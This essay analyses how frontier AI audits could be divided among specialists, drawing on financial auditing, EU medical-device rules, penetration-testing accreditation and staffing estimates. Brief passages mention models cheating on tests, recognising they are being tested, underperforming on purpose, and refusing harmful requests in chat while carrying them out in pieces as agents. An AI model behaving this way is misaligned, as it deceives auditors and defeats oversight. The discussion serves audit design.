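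Another test used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002, which forced its clients to find new auditors. Some moved to an auditor that was more specialised in their industry than Andersen had been, and some to one that was less specialised. Minutti-Meza found no significant change in the quality of their accounts.

Minutti-Meza points out that none of this shows industry knowledge is useless. A firm with a small market share may have learned an industry by auditing private companies or by hiring people from it. If many "non-specialists" are in fact experts, comparing the two groups will hide a real benefit. Audousset-Coulier, Jeny-Cazavan and Jiang (2013) also compared 35 ways of measuring specialisation and found that the choice of measure changed which firms counted as specialists.

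The selection problem would be worse for AI. Suppose models tested by outside biologists cause fewer incidents than other models. The biologists may have found dangers that the developers then fixed, or careful developers may be more likely to hire biologists. Minutti-Meza could look for similar companies among thousands, but there are only a few frontier developers. AI also has no good equivalent of a restatement, since the worst harms are rare and a model that has caused none may still be dangerous. For now, a tester's list of past clients is very weak evidence of how good the tester is.

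### When specialists seem to help

Later studies have examined when specialisation matters. Aobdia, Siddiqui and Vinelli, in *Heterogeneity in Expertise in a Credence Goods Setting*, studied the partners who lead audits at the four largest audit firms in the US. Clients of specialist partners were less likely to restate their accounts, but only when the audit was difficult. These clients paid more even when the audit was simple.

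The researchers explain this by treating an audit as a "credence good", a service whose buyer can't tell how much of it they needed. For example, a driver who doesn't know whether a noise comes from a loose bolt or a failing gearbox may pay for the best mechanic in town even if the car only needs a bolt tightened.

In a 2016 draft on the same subject, Aobdia and colleagues had found no link between specialist partners and audit quality. An effect that appears only after researchers split their data deserves some suspicion, because if they try enough splits, one will usually show an effect by chance. But this split follows from an economic model and makes sense, since a specialist can hardly improve on an easy audit that anyone would get right. In the draft, partners who described themselves as specialists in the client's industry also led about 90 per cent of the audits. The label doesn't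 help anyone choose an auditor when nearly every partner claims it, and the same could easily happen with "AI safety expert".

If the result about difficult audits carries over to AI testing, specialists are most valuable where the answer isn't obvious. Someone without a biology degree can run a multiple-choice test that has a reliable answer key, so a virologist's time is better used judging whether a model's unusual advice about a failed experiment would work.

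Specialists may not be much use at first. In *Audit Quality and Specialist Tenure*, Gaver and Utke (2018) found that firms that had only recently become specialists did no better than non-specialists, and estimated that they took two to three years to improve. That is close to the three years of experience in the EU code, but the study measured how long a firm had held a large market share, not how long its staff had worked in the field. The finding has also been controversial, and Gaver and Utke published a response in 2021. In AI, much of what a tester had learned about particular models would be out of date after two or three years.

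Studies have reached different conclusions about whether working in many industries improves auditing. A study described in NC State University's *Having Clients From Many Industries Can Hurt the Effectiveness of Auditing Firms* found that the more industries a firm audited, the more likely its clients were to restate their accounts. But according to an abstract of Dekeyser, He and colleagues' *Auditor industry range and audit quality* (2024), auditors who had worked in more industries were more likely to make clients correct their accounts, and the effect was stronger for auditors who were also specialists.

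Both could be right. A firm with clients in 15 industries may have too few people who know any one industry well, while a bank specialist who has also audited shops and factories may notice when a bank's explanation sounds odd. Related experience also seems to help. *Beyond Industry Boundaries* (2025) links knowledge of industries that trade with the client's own to better audits and lower fees. *The opportunity for partner industry knowledge sharing within audit offices* (2025) found fewer restatements where partners had more opportunity to share industry knowledge with colleagues.

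These are all correlations, and the selection problem may affect them too. They are still a reason not to keep biology and cyber testers entirely apart. Although neither can do the other's job, both need to be able to tell when a model is cheating on a test or has recognised that it is being tested.

### Relying on someone else's expertise

An auditor can't be an expert in everything a company owns. An oil company's accounts depend on how much oil is underground, and a pension fund's depend on how long its members will live. US rules allow the auditor to rely on a specialist for such questions, but the auditor is still responsible for the conclusion.

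The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the audits of US public companies, sets these rules. The PCAOB's *AS 1210* covers outside specialists whom the audit firm hires. The auditor has to:

- assess the specialist's qualifications, reputation and experience of this particular type of work
- look for ties to the company, such as a job, an investment or a family relationship
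- agree with the specialist, and record, who will test the data, the assumptions and the methods
- read the specialist's report and check that its conclusions fit the specialist's own results and the other evidence

If something doesn't fit, or the specialist's report contains a disclaimer that limits its use, the auditor normally has to do more work or ask the specialist to do it. The auditor must not use a specialist who lacks the necessary skill. A specialist with ties to the company is sometimes acceptable, but the auditor has to examine their work more closely.

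The rules treat a company's own specialist with more caution, because that person helped to produce the figures. The PCAOB's *Considerations for Audit Firms Using the Work of Specialists* (2025), a staff guide, gives the example of an engineer who estimates an oil company's reserves, reports to its finance chief and is paid partly according to its earnings. The auditor would need much stronger evidence for those estimates than for the work of a respected outside actuary with no other ties to the client. The auditor does not have to redo the calculation or check every technical detail in either case.

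Suppose a lead auditor, who is responsible for a whole AI audit, hires a food microbiologist to mark a chatbot's answers about canning. Without knowing any microbiology, the lead auditor can check that the microbiologist doesn't advise the chatbot's developer, that the chatbot produced the marked conversations, and that the totals in the report match the marks. The lead auditor can also ask why the report excludes cooks at high altitude. Most of the older professions' approach to specialists would carry over to AI directly, including the distinction between the auditor's specialists and those of the organisation being audited. Biologists who helped a developer write its tests are the developer's specialists, even if they feel independent.

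The methods are harder to judge. An accountant who reviews a property valuation can compare it with recent sales and with methods that valuers have used for decades. Auditors have no comparable set of accepted methods for deciding how much a chatbot would help a novice make a weapon. The lead auditor could have a second biologist mark a sample of the answers without seeing the first one's marks. If the two disagree as much as the psychiatrists who rated chatbots' answers on suicide did, the audit should report the disagreement, because the lead auditor cannot settle it.

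Even in finance, auditors don't always follow the rules. The PCAOB's inspectors have found auditors who simply put the company specialist's report in the file, and others who worked without a specialist in areas they didn't understand. Some checked the financial data given to a specialist but not the geological data behind an estimate of oil reserves. An AI auditor could make a similar mistake by checking the arithmetic in a biology report without asking which version of the model produced the answers.

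Auditors who hire specialists also don't always listen to them. Griffith (2019), in *Auditors, Specialists, and Professional Jurisdiction in Audits of Fair Values*, interviewed 28 auditors and 14 valuation specialists. The auditors tended to make the specialists' work fit their own views, and Griffith concludes that they used specialists to create "comfort, but not insight". Interviews can't show how often this happens, but the auditor usually controls the final report, which makes it tempting to tone down an awkward finding. An AI audit could reduce this temptation by publishing each specialist's conclusion in the specialist's own words.

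The PCAOB revised its rules on specialists in 2018, and the changes applied to audits of financial years ending on or after 15 December 2020. A later review was modestly encouraging. About a third of audit firms said that the new requirements, which also covered accounting estimates, had improved their work, while others saw little effect, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Accounting Today's *Audit firms turning more to outside specialists for help* reports that audit teams became more likely to use specialists, especially at smaller firms. In audits that used specialists, the average time they spent didn't change.

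The PCAOB counts information technology as a specialised part of auditing, so *AS 1210* does not cover people with that expertise, and the auditor supervises them under the ordinary rules for the audit team. AI auditors could reasonably treat elicitation and test design the same way, because every audit of a model's behaviour needs these skills, while only some need a virologist.

### Codes for medical devices

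Under the US rules, each auditor decides whether a specialist is good enough. Under the EU's rules for medical devices, EU countries make part of that decision in advance. Many devices need approval from a notified body, an organisation that an EU country has designated to assess them, and each body may assess only the types its designation covers.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/2185* (2017) lists the codes that define these types. There are 71 codes for medical devices other than laboratory tests, and one device can need several. A pacemaker, for example, would come under the code for implants that stimulate or monitor the body, and would probably also need the codes for sterile devices, devices that use software and devices made with electronic components. Being competent to assess dental implants doesn't qualify a body to assess pacemakers.

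Under European Commission guidance, notified bodies also use some of the codes to choose who reviews a device's technical documents, and others to choose who inspects the factory. RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, reports that the guidance states that the codes "may be very broad" and that matching staff to them is not always straightforward. The guidance still requires the body to make sure that each team has the right expertise.

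AI regulators could copy the principle that an auditor's approval covers only the work it has shown it can do. SecureBio might be approved for biology and Irregular for cyber, and neither could sign off audits in the other's subject. The codes for laboratory tests also include some for knowledge of a technique, such as microscopy. An AI equivalent might cover uplift trials, since an organisation can know a lot about viruses without having run an experiment on people.

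But a pacemaker needs only a few codes, so one notified body can hold them all and reach a conclusion on its own. A general-purpose model would need so many that several auditors would probably have to share the work, and someone would have to combine their results into one conclusion.

A list of codes can also go out of date. The 2017 list has separate codes for metal and plastic processing but none for AI. A simple program that calculates a drug dose and a neural network that looks for tumours could both come under "Software", although assessing the network takes different skills. New kinds of AI test appear every few months, so a regulator would have to either revise its list often or keep the codes broad and examine each team's expertise directly.

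### Exams for penetration testers

Penetration testers can prove their skill more directly, by breaking into something. CREST, an international non-profit, accredits security companies and examines individual testers. In the UK, the National Cyber Security Centre's CHECK scheme approves companies to test government systems. Both have treated networks and web applications as separate specialisms, so qualifying in one doesn't automatically qualify a tester in the other.

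A practical exam tests whether candidates can find weaknesses that the examiners have planted, something a doctorate or three years in a job doesn't show. This would work well for some AI testing. An examiner could give candidates a model that behaves badly only in Swahili, or only in long conversations, and see who notices. It would work less well for mental-health harm, because an exam needs a correct answer and the experts often disagree about what that is. Exams would also need to be replaced often, since prompts that expose one model's weaknesses may not work on the next.

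The European Central Bank published the TIBER-EU framework in 2018 for testing banks and other financial institutions. One team studies who might attack the institution and how, and a red team then imitates those attacks on its live systems. The framework therefore treats threat modelling and attacking as separate skills, much as FAR.AI's consortium does for biological risks.

In a bank test, the red team attacks the real bank, with its real staff and defences, so a successful break-in is strong evidence that a criminal could do the same. Most AI tests lack this advantage. An accredited biology tester might be excellent at running a proxy test, but accreditation couldn't show that the proxy predicts real-world outcomes.

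### General auditors under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act takes a more general approach to expertise. It requires the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to pay for an independent audit every year. Auditors check whether a platform has met its obligations and give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative.

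The obligations vary widely. Some are procedural, such as giving users a way to complain when the platform removes a post. Others require the platform to assess and reduce the risks it poses to elections, public health, children and people's mental well-being. Auditors must be technically competent and have proven expertise in risk management, but the law doesn't require a separate specialist for each of these risks.

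The first audit reports came out in late 2024. Large accounting and consulting firms carried out most of the audits, and EY audited both Meta and Google. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, instead chose Holistic AI, a company that specialises in assessing AI systems.

An accounting firm is well equipped to check a platform's complaints system. It can draw a sample of complaints, see how long the platform took to answer them and compare this with the platform's rules. But judging a risk assessment on teenagers' mental health requires people who study teenagers, and an auditor without them may check only that the document exists and covers the required headings.

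Yearly audits of frontier developers, such as those Illinois will require, could have the same weakness. General firms can start quickly because they already have staff, procedures and rules on independence. But readers of a single opinion on a whole company can't tell which parts rest on specialist knowledge.

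## How could AI audits be divided among specialists?

Someone renovating a house can hire a builder who employs an electrician and a plumber, or one who subcontracts to them. The three can also bid for the job as partners, or the owner can hire each separately and collect a certificate from each. The work may be equally good in every case, but the arrangements differ in who promises that the whole house is safe, which matters if water gets into the wiring.

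The same choices arise in AI audits. Anderljung and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no single team could have the expertise to answer every relevant question about a frontier model. If that is right, specialists will have to divide the work, and someone will have to take responsibility for the result.

### Four designs

The simplest design is a single firm that has its own biologists, security testers, psychologists and statisticians, signs the report and is responsible for all of it. Colleagues can easily compare findings, so a biologist who gets oddly bad answers from a model can ask the cyber testers whether it seemed to underperform on purpose for them too. But few organisations could keep all these people busy. AISI comes closest, with over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding, according to Brundage and colleagues.

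In the second design, a lead auditor hires specialist subcontractors and is responsible for the whole audit. Financial auditors already use outside specialists this way. Ema, Sato and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* that AI auditors could also be the specialists in someone else's audit. For example, if a bank uses AI to estimate how many loans will go bad, its financial auditors could bring in an AI auditor to examine that program and still be responsible for the audit of the accounts.

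A consortium is a group of organisations that take on an audit together, much as FAR.AI and its partners did with the EU's work on CBRN risks. The members decide who is responsible for the conclusion. They can all sign it, or a leader can sign for everyone, which makes the consortium much like a lead auditor with subcontractors. If each member signs only its own chapter, nobody is responsible for the overall conclusion.

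In the last design, auditors who may never meet issue separate certificates for each risk. Some narrow certificates for AI already exist. The US accounting firm Aprio can certify companies' AI management systems under an accreditation that took effect in April 2026, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (2026). URAC runs an accreditation programme for AI in health care. Separate certificates are easy to update, because a developer that changes how its model reads web pages might need to renew only the cybersecurity certificate. But each certifier is responsible only for its own certificate. A buyer who wants to know whether the whole product is safe has to combine the certificates, and may not notice that one is missing.

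The certificates may also be based on incompatible standards. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, argue that the spread of inconsistent, quickly outdated standards can do harm. They want a permanent board to maintain audit standards, as other bodies do in aviation and accounting.

For frontier models, a lead auditor with subcontractors looks like the best of the four designs. The lead auditor can use specialists wherever they currently work, and one organisation remains responsible for anything they miss.

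### The proposal in *Frontier AI Auditing*

Brundage and colleagues set out this design in the most detail. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, founded AVERI, a non-profit that advocates independent audits (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). Several of his co-authors work for organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, that already test models and could gain from a rule requiring audits. These co-authors also know better than most people what testing involves.

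Under the proposal, the lead auditor coordinates the specialists and takes responsibility for the audit's scope, assessments, conclusions and report. The team needs deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, plus specialists in any subjects the audit covers, such as CBRN. The lead auditor can hire these people as subcontractors or form a consortium. For example, a large accounting firm could partner with a small biology-testing firm and write its own duties into the smaller firm's contract.

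Developers often hire penetration testers under separate contracts. Brundage and colleagues would let this continue as long as the lead auditor sees the results. The lead auditor would then check for gaps between ordinary security risks, such as theft of trade secrets, and risks specific to AI, such as tampering with a model's training data.

They also propose an accreditation scheme similar to driving licences. Everyone would first show basic competence in AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Specialists could then add endorsements, as drivers do for lorries. The suggested endorsements are capability evaluation, alignment, control, information security, cybersecurity and biosecurity. These are only examples, but they omit mental health, even though the paper's list of risks includes addiction to AI and help with self-harm. Organisations could also earn accreditation, based on their staff's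 credentials and their systems for checking quality.

People without accreditation could still do limited jobs, such as technical analysis. This exception is sensible because a virologist who spends two weeks a year on AI testing may not want to study audit methods, and the lead auditor can supply that knowledge. Brundage and colleagues also hope to train academic researchers, including graduate students, who have many of the technical skills and might welcome the extra income.

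The accreditation scheme is still a recommendation, and so is the body that would inspect auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Narrower schemes have started, and in 2026 Sensiba announced that it had received provisional accreditation to audit AI agents against the AIUC-1 standard. Full accreditation depends on a witness audit, in which an assessor watches the firm carry out a real audit. This is better evidence of skill than a CV, though it covers only one audit.

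How much specialist help an audit needs depends on how much confidence it is meant to give. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, with cost estimates that they call very uncertain:

| Level | Typical length | Who audits | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | One evaluation organisation or a small team | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Several months | Accredited organisations, with specialist subcontractors where needed | $1 million or more |
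| 3. High | Several years | Several accredited auditors, whose lead can hire specialist teams | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Accredited lead auditors and many subcontractors, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and, soon, level 2 for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they thought levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible.

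A level 1 audit may come from a single organisation that specialises in one kind of risk. Such an audit could be competent without covering other risks, so the report needs to list what the audit left out, as Brundage and colleagues would require.

### What nine other audit systems suggest

Brundage and colleagues mainly describe private auditors. In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues asked which audits governments should do themselves. They compared nine existing auditing systems, which cover aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, credit ratings, large online platforms, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. All are American except the one for online platforms, which is the EU's.

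The researchers rated each case as low, medium or high on seven factors:

- how uncertain the risks are
- how badly outsiders could be hurt
- how much it costs to check a company's claims
- how sensitive the information is
- how far a few firms dominate the market
- how much attention the public pays
- how rare and specialised the auditors' skills are, which they call skill specificity

Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where the first four factors were high and a few firms dominated the market. In aviation, public bodies help write the tests, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies only check the auditors.

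Stein and colleagues divided AI audits into three kinds. Governance audits examine how a developer manages risk, and compliance auditors can do much of this work. Security audits check whether outsiders could steal or tamper with the developer's systems, which requires security professionals. Model audits test the AI itself. Machine-learning engineers can run benchmarks, but attempts to bring out dangerous behaviour also need experts in the kind of harm being tested, and studies of AI's effects on society need social scientists.

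They recommend that public bodies take part directly in model audits of critical risks, especially where testers need sensitive information or access to a model's internal workings. Private firms could do the governance audits, most security audits and the simpler model tests, with a public body overseeing them. Direct public involvement makes sense for nuclear risks, where a private auditor may not be allowed to know the answers. It is less obviously right for cyber risks, because much of the expertise is in private firms such as Irregular.

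To estimate how many staff a public body would need, they scaled the number of government auditors in other industries to the $25 billion revenue of the US generative AI industry in 2024. Scaling from medical devices gave 100 to 200 people, from aviation 600 to 900, and from nuclear cybersecurity 1,250 to 2,000. They concluded that a large jurisdiction such as the US might need hundreds of staff.

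These numbers are very rough, as the researchers acknowledge. The nuclear estimate multiplies a team of about 40 people by at least 30, because the nuclear cybersecurity market is so small. Revenue is also a poor guide to how much audit work is needed. If AI companies earned ten times as much from the same number of models, the estimated number of auditors would also be ten times as high.

The ratings also don't show whether governments should treat AI auditing more like accounting or more like nuclear safety. With low counted as 1 and high as 3, company accounting averaged 1.43 across the factors and nuclear cybersecurity averaged 2.66. AI could score anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86, depending on how dangerous it turns out to be and how the industry develops. The study describes who audits each industry but doesn't measure whether they do it well.

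Stein and colleagues advise auditors to concentrate on one or two subfields so that the young field matures faster. The advice is reasonable, but the study didn't compare specialist auditors with generalists. It measures skill specificity by the average salary for a relevant job, on the assumption that rare skills cost more. A salary shows how scarce a skill is, but not whether it carries over to another subject. Accounting, for example, scores low by this measure, although large accounting firms specialise by industry.

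### How many specialists would it take?

Suppose five developers each release four models a year, and every model needs an assessment for each of four risks. That makes 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 assessments a year. Stein and colleagues assume that collecting evidence on a single threat could take up to a dozen auditors. If each assessment takes 12 people 20 working days, the total is 80 × 12 × 20 = 19,200 person-days, or about 87 full-time staff at 220 working days a year.

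This number is encouraging because Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that a few hundred people worked full time on testing frontier AI at specialised non-profits and government institutes. But the 87 staff would only run assessments, while today's testers also do research and build new tests. The total also depends heavily on team size. Stein and colleagues collected estimates from 11 people at developers, regulators, universities and non-profits. The estimates for expert red teaming of critical risks ranged from 10 to 100 people for a month. With 100 people on each assessment, the total would be about 727 staff.

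The bigger problem is timing. Each release needs 48 people (12 for each risk) for 20 working days. A staff of 87 is enough only if releases are evenly spaced, with slightly fewer than two under test at any time. Two releases at once need 96 people. If all five developers release a model in the same month, the audits need 240.

If only 96 people were available, enough for two full teams per risk, two developers would get their results after four weeks, two more after eight, and the last after twelve. GPT-6.2 Astra came out less than 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra, so the last developer could have a newer model ready before the auditors had finished assessing the old one. Employing 240 people would remove the queue, but they would have assessments to run only about 36 per cent of the time. They could spend some of the remaining time building new tests if that work were funded.

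Replacing the specialists with generalists wouldn't shorten this queue, because all four risks require testers at the same time. Specialisation causes delays when demand is uneven. For example, if three new models need only a cyber assessment, they require 36 cyber testers, but there are only 24, and the biologists can't fill in even if they are free.

Demand for auditors has already begun to cluster around one deadline. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The agreement is voluntary and doesn't say when the auditors must finish. That lets auditors spread out the work, but a company could also hire one on time and have no results to show a year later.

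*Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes a Massachusetts bill that would require yearly audits of whether developers follow their safety practices, and independent evaluations of catastrophic risks about every four months. A fixed timetable like this might help, because regulators could stagger the dates so that developers don't all need the same testers at once. But an evaluation two months after a model's release would be too late to inform the decision to release it.

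Stein and colleagues suggest keeping a pool of accredited experts in universities and companies, with contracts agreed in advance, whom a public body could call on at busy times. The pool would work best for marking answers and reviewing test designs, because elicitation skills go out of date quickly.

### Risks that fall between specialists

Studies of financial auditing give only mixed support to the case for specialisation. Dividing the work also creates problems, the most serious being that some dangers may not be assigned to any auditor.

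Suppose a criminal has a model write an email in the style of a company's finance director, gets a password from the reply and then uses the model to move through the company's network. The manipulation specialists have tested whether the model can change people's political opinions, and the cyber specialists have tested it on a range like Zero Energy, which has no real users to fool. Nobody has tested this attack, even though both teams may have done excellent work.

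Brundage and colleagues call this sort of mistake an "abstraction error", which means treating a finding about one part as if it applied to the whole. In their other examples, an audit might approve a developer's well-behaved public model but miss a riskier version that the developer's staff use, or a model might refuse harmful requests in a chat but carry them out in pieces when it works as an agent.

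Their remedy is to have the lead auditor examine the company as a whole, including its models, computing hardware and decision-making. So far this is mainly a proposal. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviews the literature on system integration audits, which look at how the parts of an AI system work together. Over half of the documents did not specify the auditor, and more than 66 per cent of the audits were concepts or proposals.

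A lead auditor could take a simpler precaution now. Before testing starts, the specialists could meet, trace a few attacks and accidents from beginning to end, and write down who will test each step. In the email example, they would see that nobody had planned to test the email.

Anderljung and colleagues suggest another safeguard, the "adversarial audit", in which several independent teams try to elicit dangerous behaviour from the same model, ideally with pay that rewards exposing flaws. One of these teams could work without an assigned risk. This would require more testers, so it makes most sense for the most capable models.

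### Who takes responsibility?

When five organisations work on an audit, each can assume that another has checked the difficult part. Brundage and colleagues list this dilution of accountability among the problems with their own proposal. They propose making the lead auditor accountable for the whole audit, and they suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, a practice that research on financial audits has linked to better results. Requiring a signature might also discourage a firm from putting its name on an audit when a subcontractor did all the substantive work.

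Lead auditors in finance already have this responsibility, but it is still a proposal for frontier AI. Signing the report would give an accountant a strong reason to choose a good virologist, but not the knowledge to check the virologist's conclusions.

Making auditors responsible also exposes them to lawsuits. Ema and colleagues ask what an auditor should owe if it approves a self-driving car's AI as safe and the AI then causes a crash. They warn that very few people will want to do audits if the liability is too heavy, and suggest considering exemptions or insurance. Small specialist firms would probably be the first to drop out, since one large claim could bankrupt them. Brundage and colleagues favour limited legal protection for auditors who follow best practice, but want to avoid leaving neither the developer nor the auditor liable. Nobody has yet shown how much protection AI auditors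 should get.

### Few clients and shared interests

An auditor that depends on one client for much of its income has a reason to keep that client happy. In other fields, a common warning sign is a client that provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees. A firm that tests only frontier models would struggle to stay below either threshold. If five developers paid it equal fees, each would provide 20 per cent of the total. It would need at least seven such clients to get below 15 per cent, and at least eleven to get below 10 per cent.

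A large accounting firm could meet the limit easily, because its AI work would be a small part of its business. A strict independence rule could therefore favour the auditors with the least specialist knowledge. Brundage and colleagues accept that frontier AI may need a higher limit. They also point out that a specialist firm could take on other clients, though this would leave it less time for frontier models.

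Another answer is to have insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy fund the audits, so that a developer couldn't punish a critical auditor by taking its business elsewhere. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a new body to handle accreditation and funding. Brundage and colleagues think that such funding models deserve urgent research, but they don't recommend a particular one because there is little evidence about how well they work. Changing who pays would solve only part of the problem if the developer could still choose which testers see a model before release, as Anthropic did when it left AISI out.

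Many of the people who know frontier models best hold shares in the companies that make them, so excluding them all might leave too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, and require everyone else on the audit to disclose theirs. Someone who had recently left a developer could work as a subcontractor with a narrow technical task. The rules would need to be detailed, because former employees of private companies may find it hard to sell their shares quickly and ordinary index funds can include AI companies.

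The proposal is practical, but it may underestimate how much a subcontractor with a narrow task can affect an audit's conclusion. If a subcontractor who owns shares in a developer decides whether the developer's model passed the main cyber test, the lead auditor's independence won't help much. Disclosing the shares lets readers know about the conflict but doesn't correct the result. For judgements that could change the conclusion, a second specialist with no shares in the developer should assess the same evidence independently.

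### Cost and scarce people

In the illustrative calculation, one release takes 48 people 20 days, or 960 person-days. At $1,000 a day per specialist, that costs $960,000 per release, or $3.84 million a year for a developer with four releases. The cost per release is close to Brundage and colleagues' estimate for a level 2 audit. A leading developer could presumably afford this, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a start-up might cancel a product instead.

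Dividing the work adds some overhead, because each organisation needs its own contract, secure access and time to learn how the developer's systems work. If every team spent three of its 20 days on this, the total would be 144 of the 960 person-days. Shared testing software, such as the kind the EU is buying separately, could save some of that time. Brundage and colleagues also expect automation to reduce costs, though auditors may use the savings for more thorough tests.

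Money can't quickly produce experienced testers, however. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Irwin interviewed, says that "the AI universe is a very small one". Irwin also reports that two members of Congress, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, are drafting a bill, not yet published, that would have the government do some of the auditing until there are enough independent auditors. The government would have to recruit from the same small group, so government auditing would help only if it trained new people or assigned staff with security clearances to risks that private auditors can't test.

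## Where is AI expertise short in regulated fields?

Regulators already oversee many of the products and decisions that now involve AI. In the EU, the organisations that approve pacemakers will also have to examine AI used to detect skin cancer. Bank supervisors have to assess lending models, and labour authorities have to assess hiring software. These institutions know their own fields well, but they have to compete with everyone else for a small number of AI specialists.

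### Three kinds of shortage

A reported shortage of AI expertise in a regulated field may mean that its assessors know too little about AI, that the available AI evaluators know too little about the field, or that too few organisations have official permission to do the work. These problems often occur together but need different remedies.

A developer might train a program to check photographs of moles for skin cancer, using 10,000 photographs for training and 2,000 others for testing. Many patients appear in both sets because doctors photographed them more than once. The program's test score may be too high because it is partly recognising patients from the training photographs. An assessor who has spent 20 years on surgical instruments might not think to ask whether the same patients appear in both sets.

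An AI evaluator would probably ask about it, but could miss that the program's alarms are less reliable where cancer is rarer. Suppose the program catches 90 per cent of cancers and correctly clears 90 per cent of harmless moles. In a specialist clinic where 30 per cent of the moles are cancerous, about 79 per cent of its alarms are right. In a family doctor's surgery where 1 per cent are cancerous, only about 8 per cent are right, or one real cancer for every 11 false alarms. The arithmetic is easy, but the evaluator also has to know that the test photographs came from specialist clinics, that family doctors will use the program, and what they are likely to do with so many false alarms.

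An organisation whose staff would catch both problems might still be unable to approve the program, because no government has designated it to do so.

The best way to measure the two shortages of knowledge would be to send several assessors the same application with planted technical and medical faults, and count how many of each they find. Figures on vacancies and how long they take to fill are easier to collect but less informative, because filling a post doesn't mean the person hired is competent. The shortage of official bodies can be measured by how many have been designated, how long designation takes and how many products are waiting.

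Delays in designating bodies can greatly reduce the number of devices assessed, even when the reviewers are competent. Suppose 20 bodies can each assess 15 AI devices a year, and manufacturers need their certificates by the end of July 2028. If governments designate all 20 at the start of 2027, the bodies can assess 475 devices in time. If governments designate them a year later, the total falls to 175. Better training for reviewers would not make up for the lost time, and designating another 20 bodies would not help if none of their reviewers noticed that the same patients were in both sets of photographs.

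### How the EU assesses a medical device that contains AI

An AI medical device goes through the same procedure as other medical devices, with extra requirements. The manufacturer determines the device's risk class under the EU's device rules, and a notified body must assess devices in the riskier classes before the manufacturer can sell them. The AI Act treats the AI as high-risk if the device needs this assessment and the AI is either the device itself or a safety component of it.

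The notified body then reviews the manufacturer's quality management system and technical documents against both sets of rules. In *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, lists the parts of the AI Act that will need extra attention, including data, logging, human oversight and the protection of fundamental rights.

If the documents don't settle a question, the body can examine the data the developer used to train and test the AI, and can run or commission its own tests. If tests and audits still aren't enough, it can look at the source code. For the mole program, a reviewer could check whether the same patients appear in both the training and test photographs, then try the program on new photographs taken by family doctors.

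The new photographs may be hard to get. Team-NB says that bodies need independent, well-documented data for such tests and that privacy law complicates access even to the developer's own data. A reviewer may therefore know which test to run but lack the data to run it, and hiring another reviewer wouldn't help.

The European Commission's proposal to amend the AI Act would have removed the provisions that let notified bodies examine and test the data behind AI in medical devices. BSI (2026), a large notified body, objected that bias and gaps in the data might then go undetected. The final law kept the provisions. BSI earns money from these assessments, but it was right, because an assessor who can't see the data has little chance of finding the repeated patients, however much they know about AI.

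### The position in December 2026

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the application of the high-risk rules to medical devices by a year.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendments take effect |
| 2 August 2027 | Every EU country should have an AI sandbox running, where companies can test products under supervision |
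| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for existing notified bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk rules apply to medical devices |

Medical devices remain directly subject to the AI Act. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products covered by the laws listed in its Section A, but apply to those in Section B through each sector's own laws. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B, and Medical Device Network reports that the European Parliament backed the move by a large majority in March 2026. The final deal moved machinery to Section B but kept medical devices in Section A.

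The law firm Taylor Wessing expects the argument to continue in a separate revision of the device rules (*AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, 2026). For that revision, the Commission has proposed making the device rules the main framework. The Commission must also specify, by August 2027, where device law already protects people well enough for parts of the AI Act to be relaxed. A notified body that hires AI staff now is therefore preparing for requirements that could still change.

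According to the European Commission (2025), countries had designated 51 bodies under the medical device regulation and 19 under the separate regulation for laboratory tests. One organisation can hold both designations, so the figures shouldn't be added together. Neither is a designation under the AI Act. In a statement on the 2026 deal, Team-NB said that designation under the AI Act could begin only after further EU and national legislation, perhaps in early 2027. On that timetable, no medical-device body would have an AI Act designation yet.

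The amended law offers a temporary way round this. Existing notified bodies may assess AI devices if an authority has already checked their independence, impartiality, integrity and staff competence under device law. According to the preamble, this power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end about six months before the rules apply to devices. The article sets only a deadline for bodies to apply. If a body applies on the last day and waits eight months for an answer, its right to assess AI devices in August 2028 could depend on whether the authorities follow the preamble or the article.

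The temporary route's condition about competent staff also relies on assessments made before the AI Act existed. Commenting on a draft with the same condition, BSI pointed out that authorities had therefore assessed these bodies' staff on medical devices and not on risks specific to AI.

Demand may be lower at first than the August 2028 deadline suggests. A manufacturer that has lawfully sold even one unit of a device before that date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Many manufacturers will presumably try to launch early. But AI products tend to change often, so some of these devices will add to demand later.

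### Do notified bodies know enough about AI?

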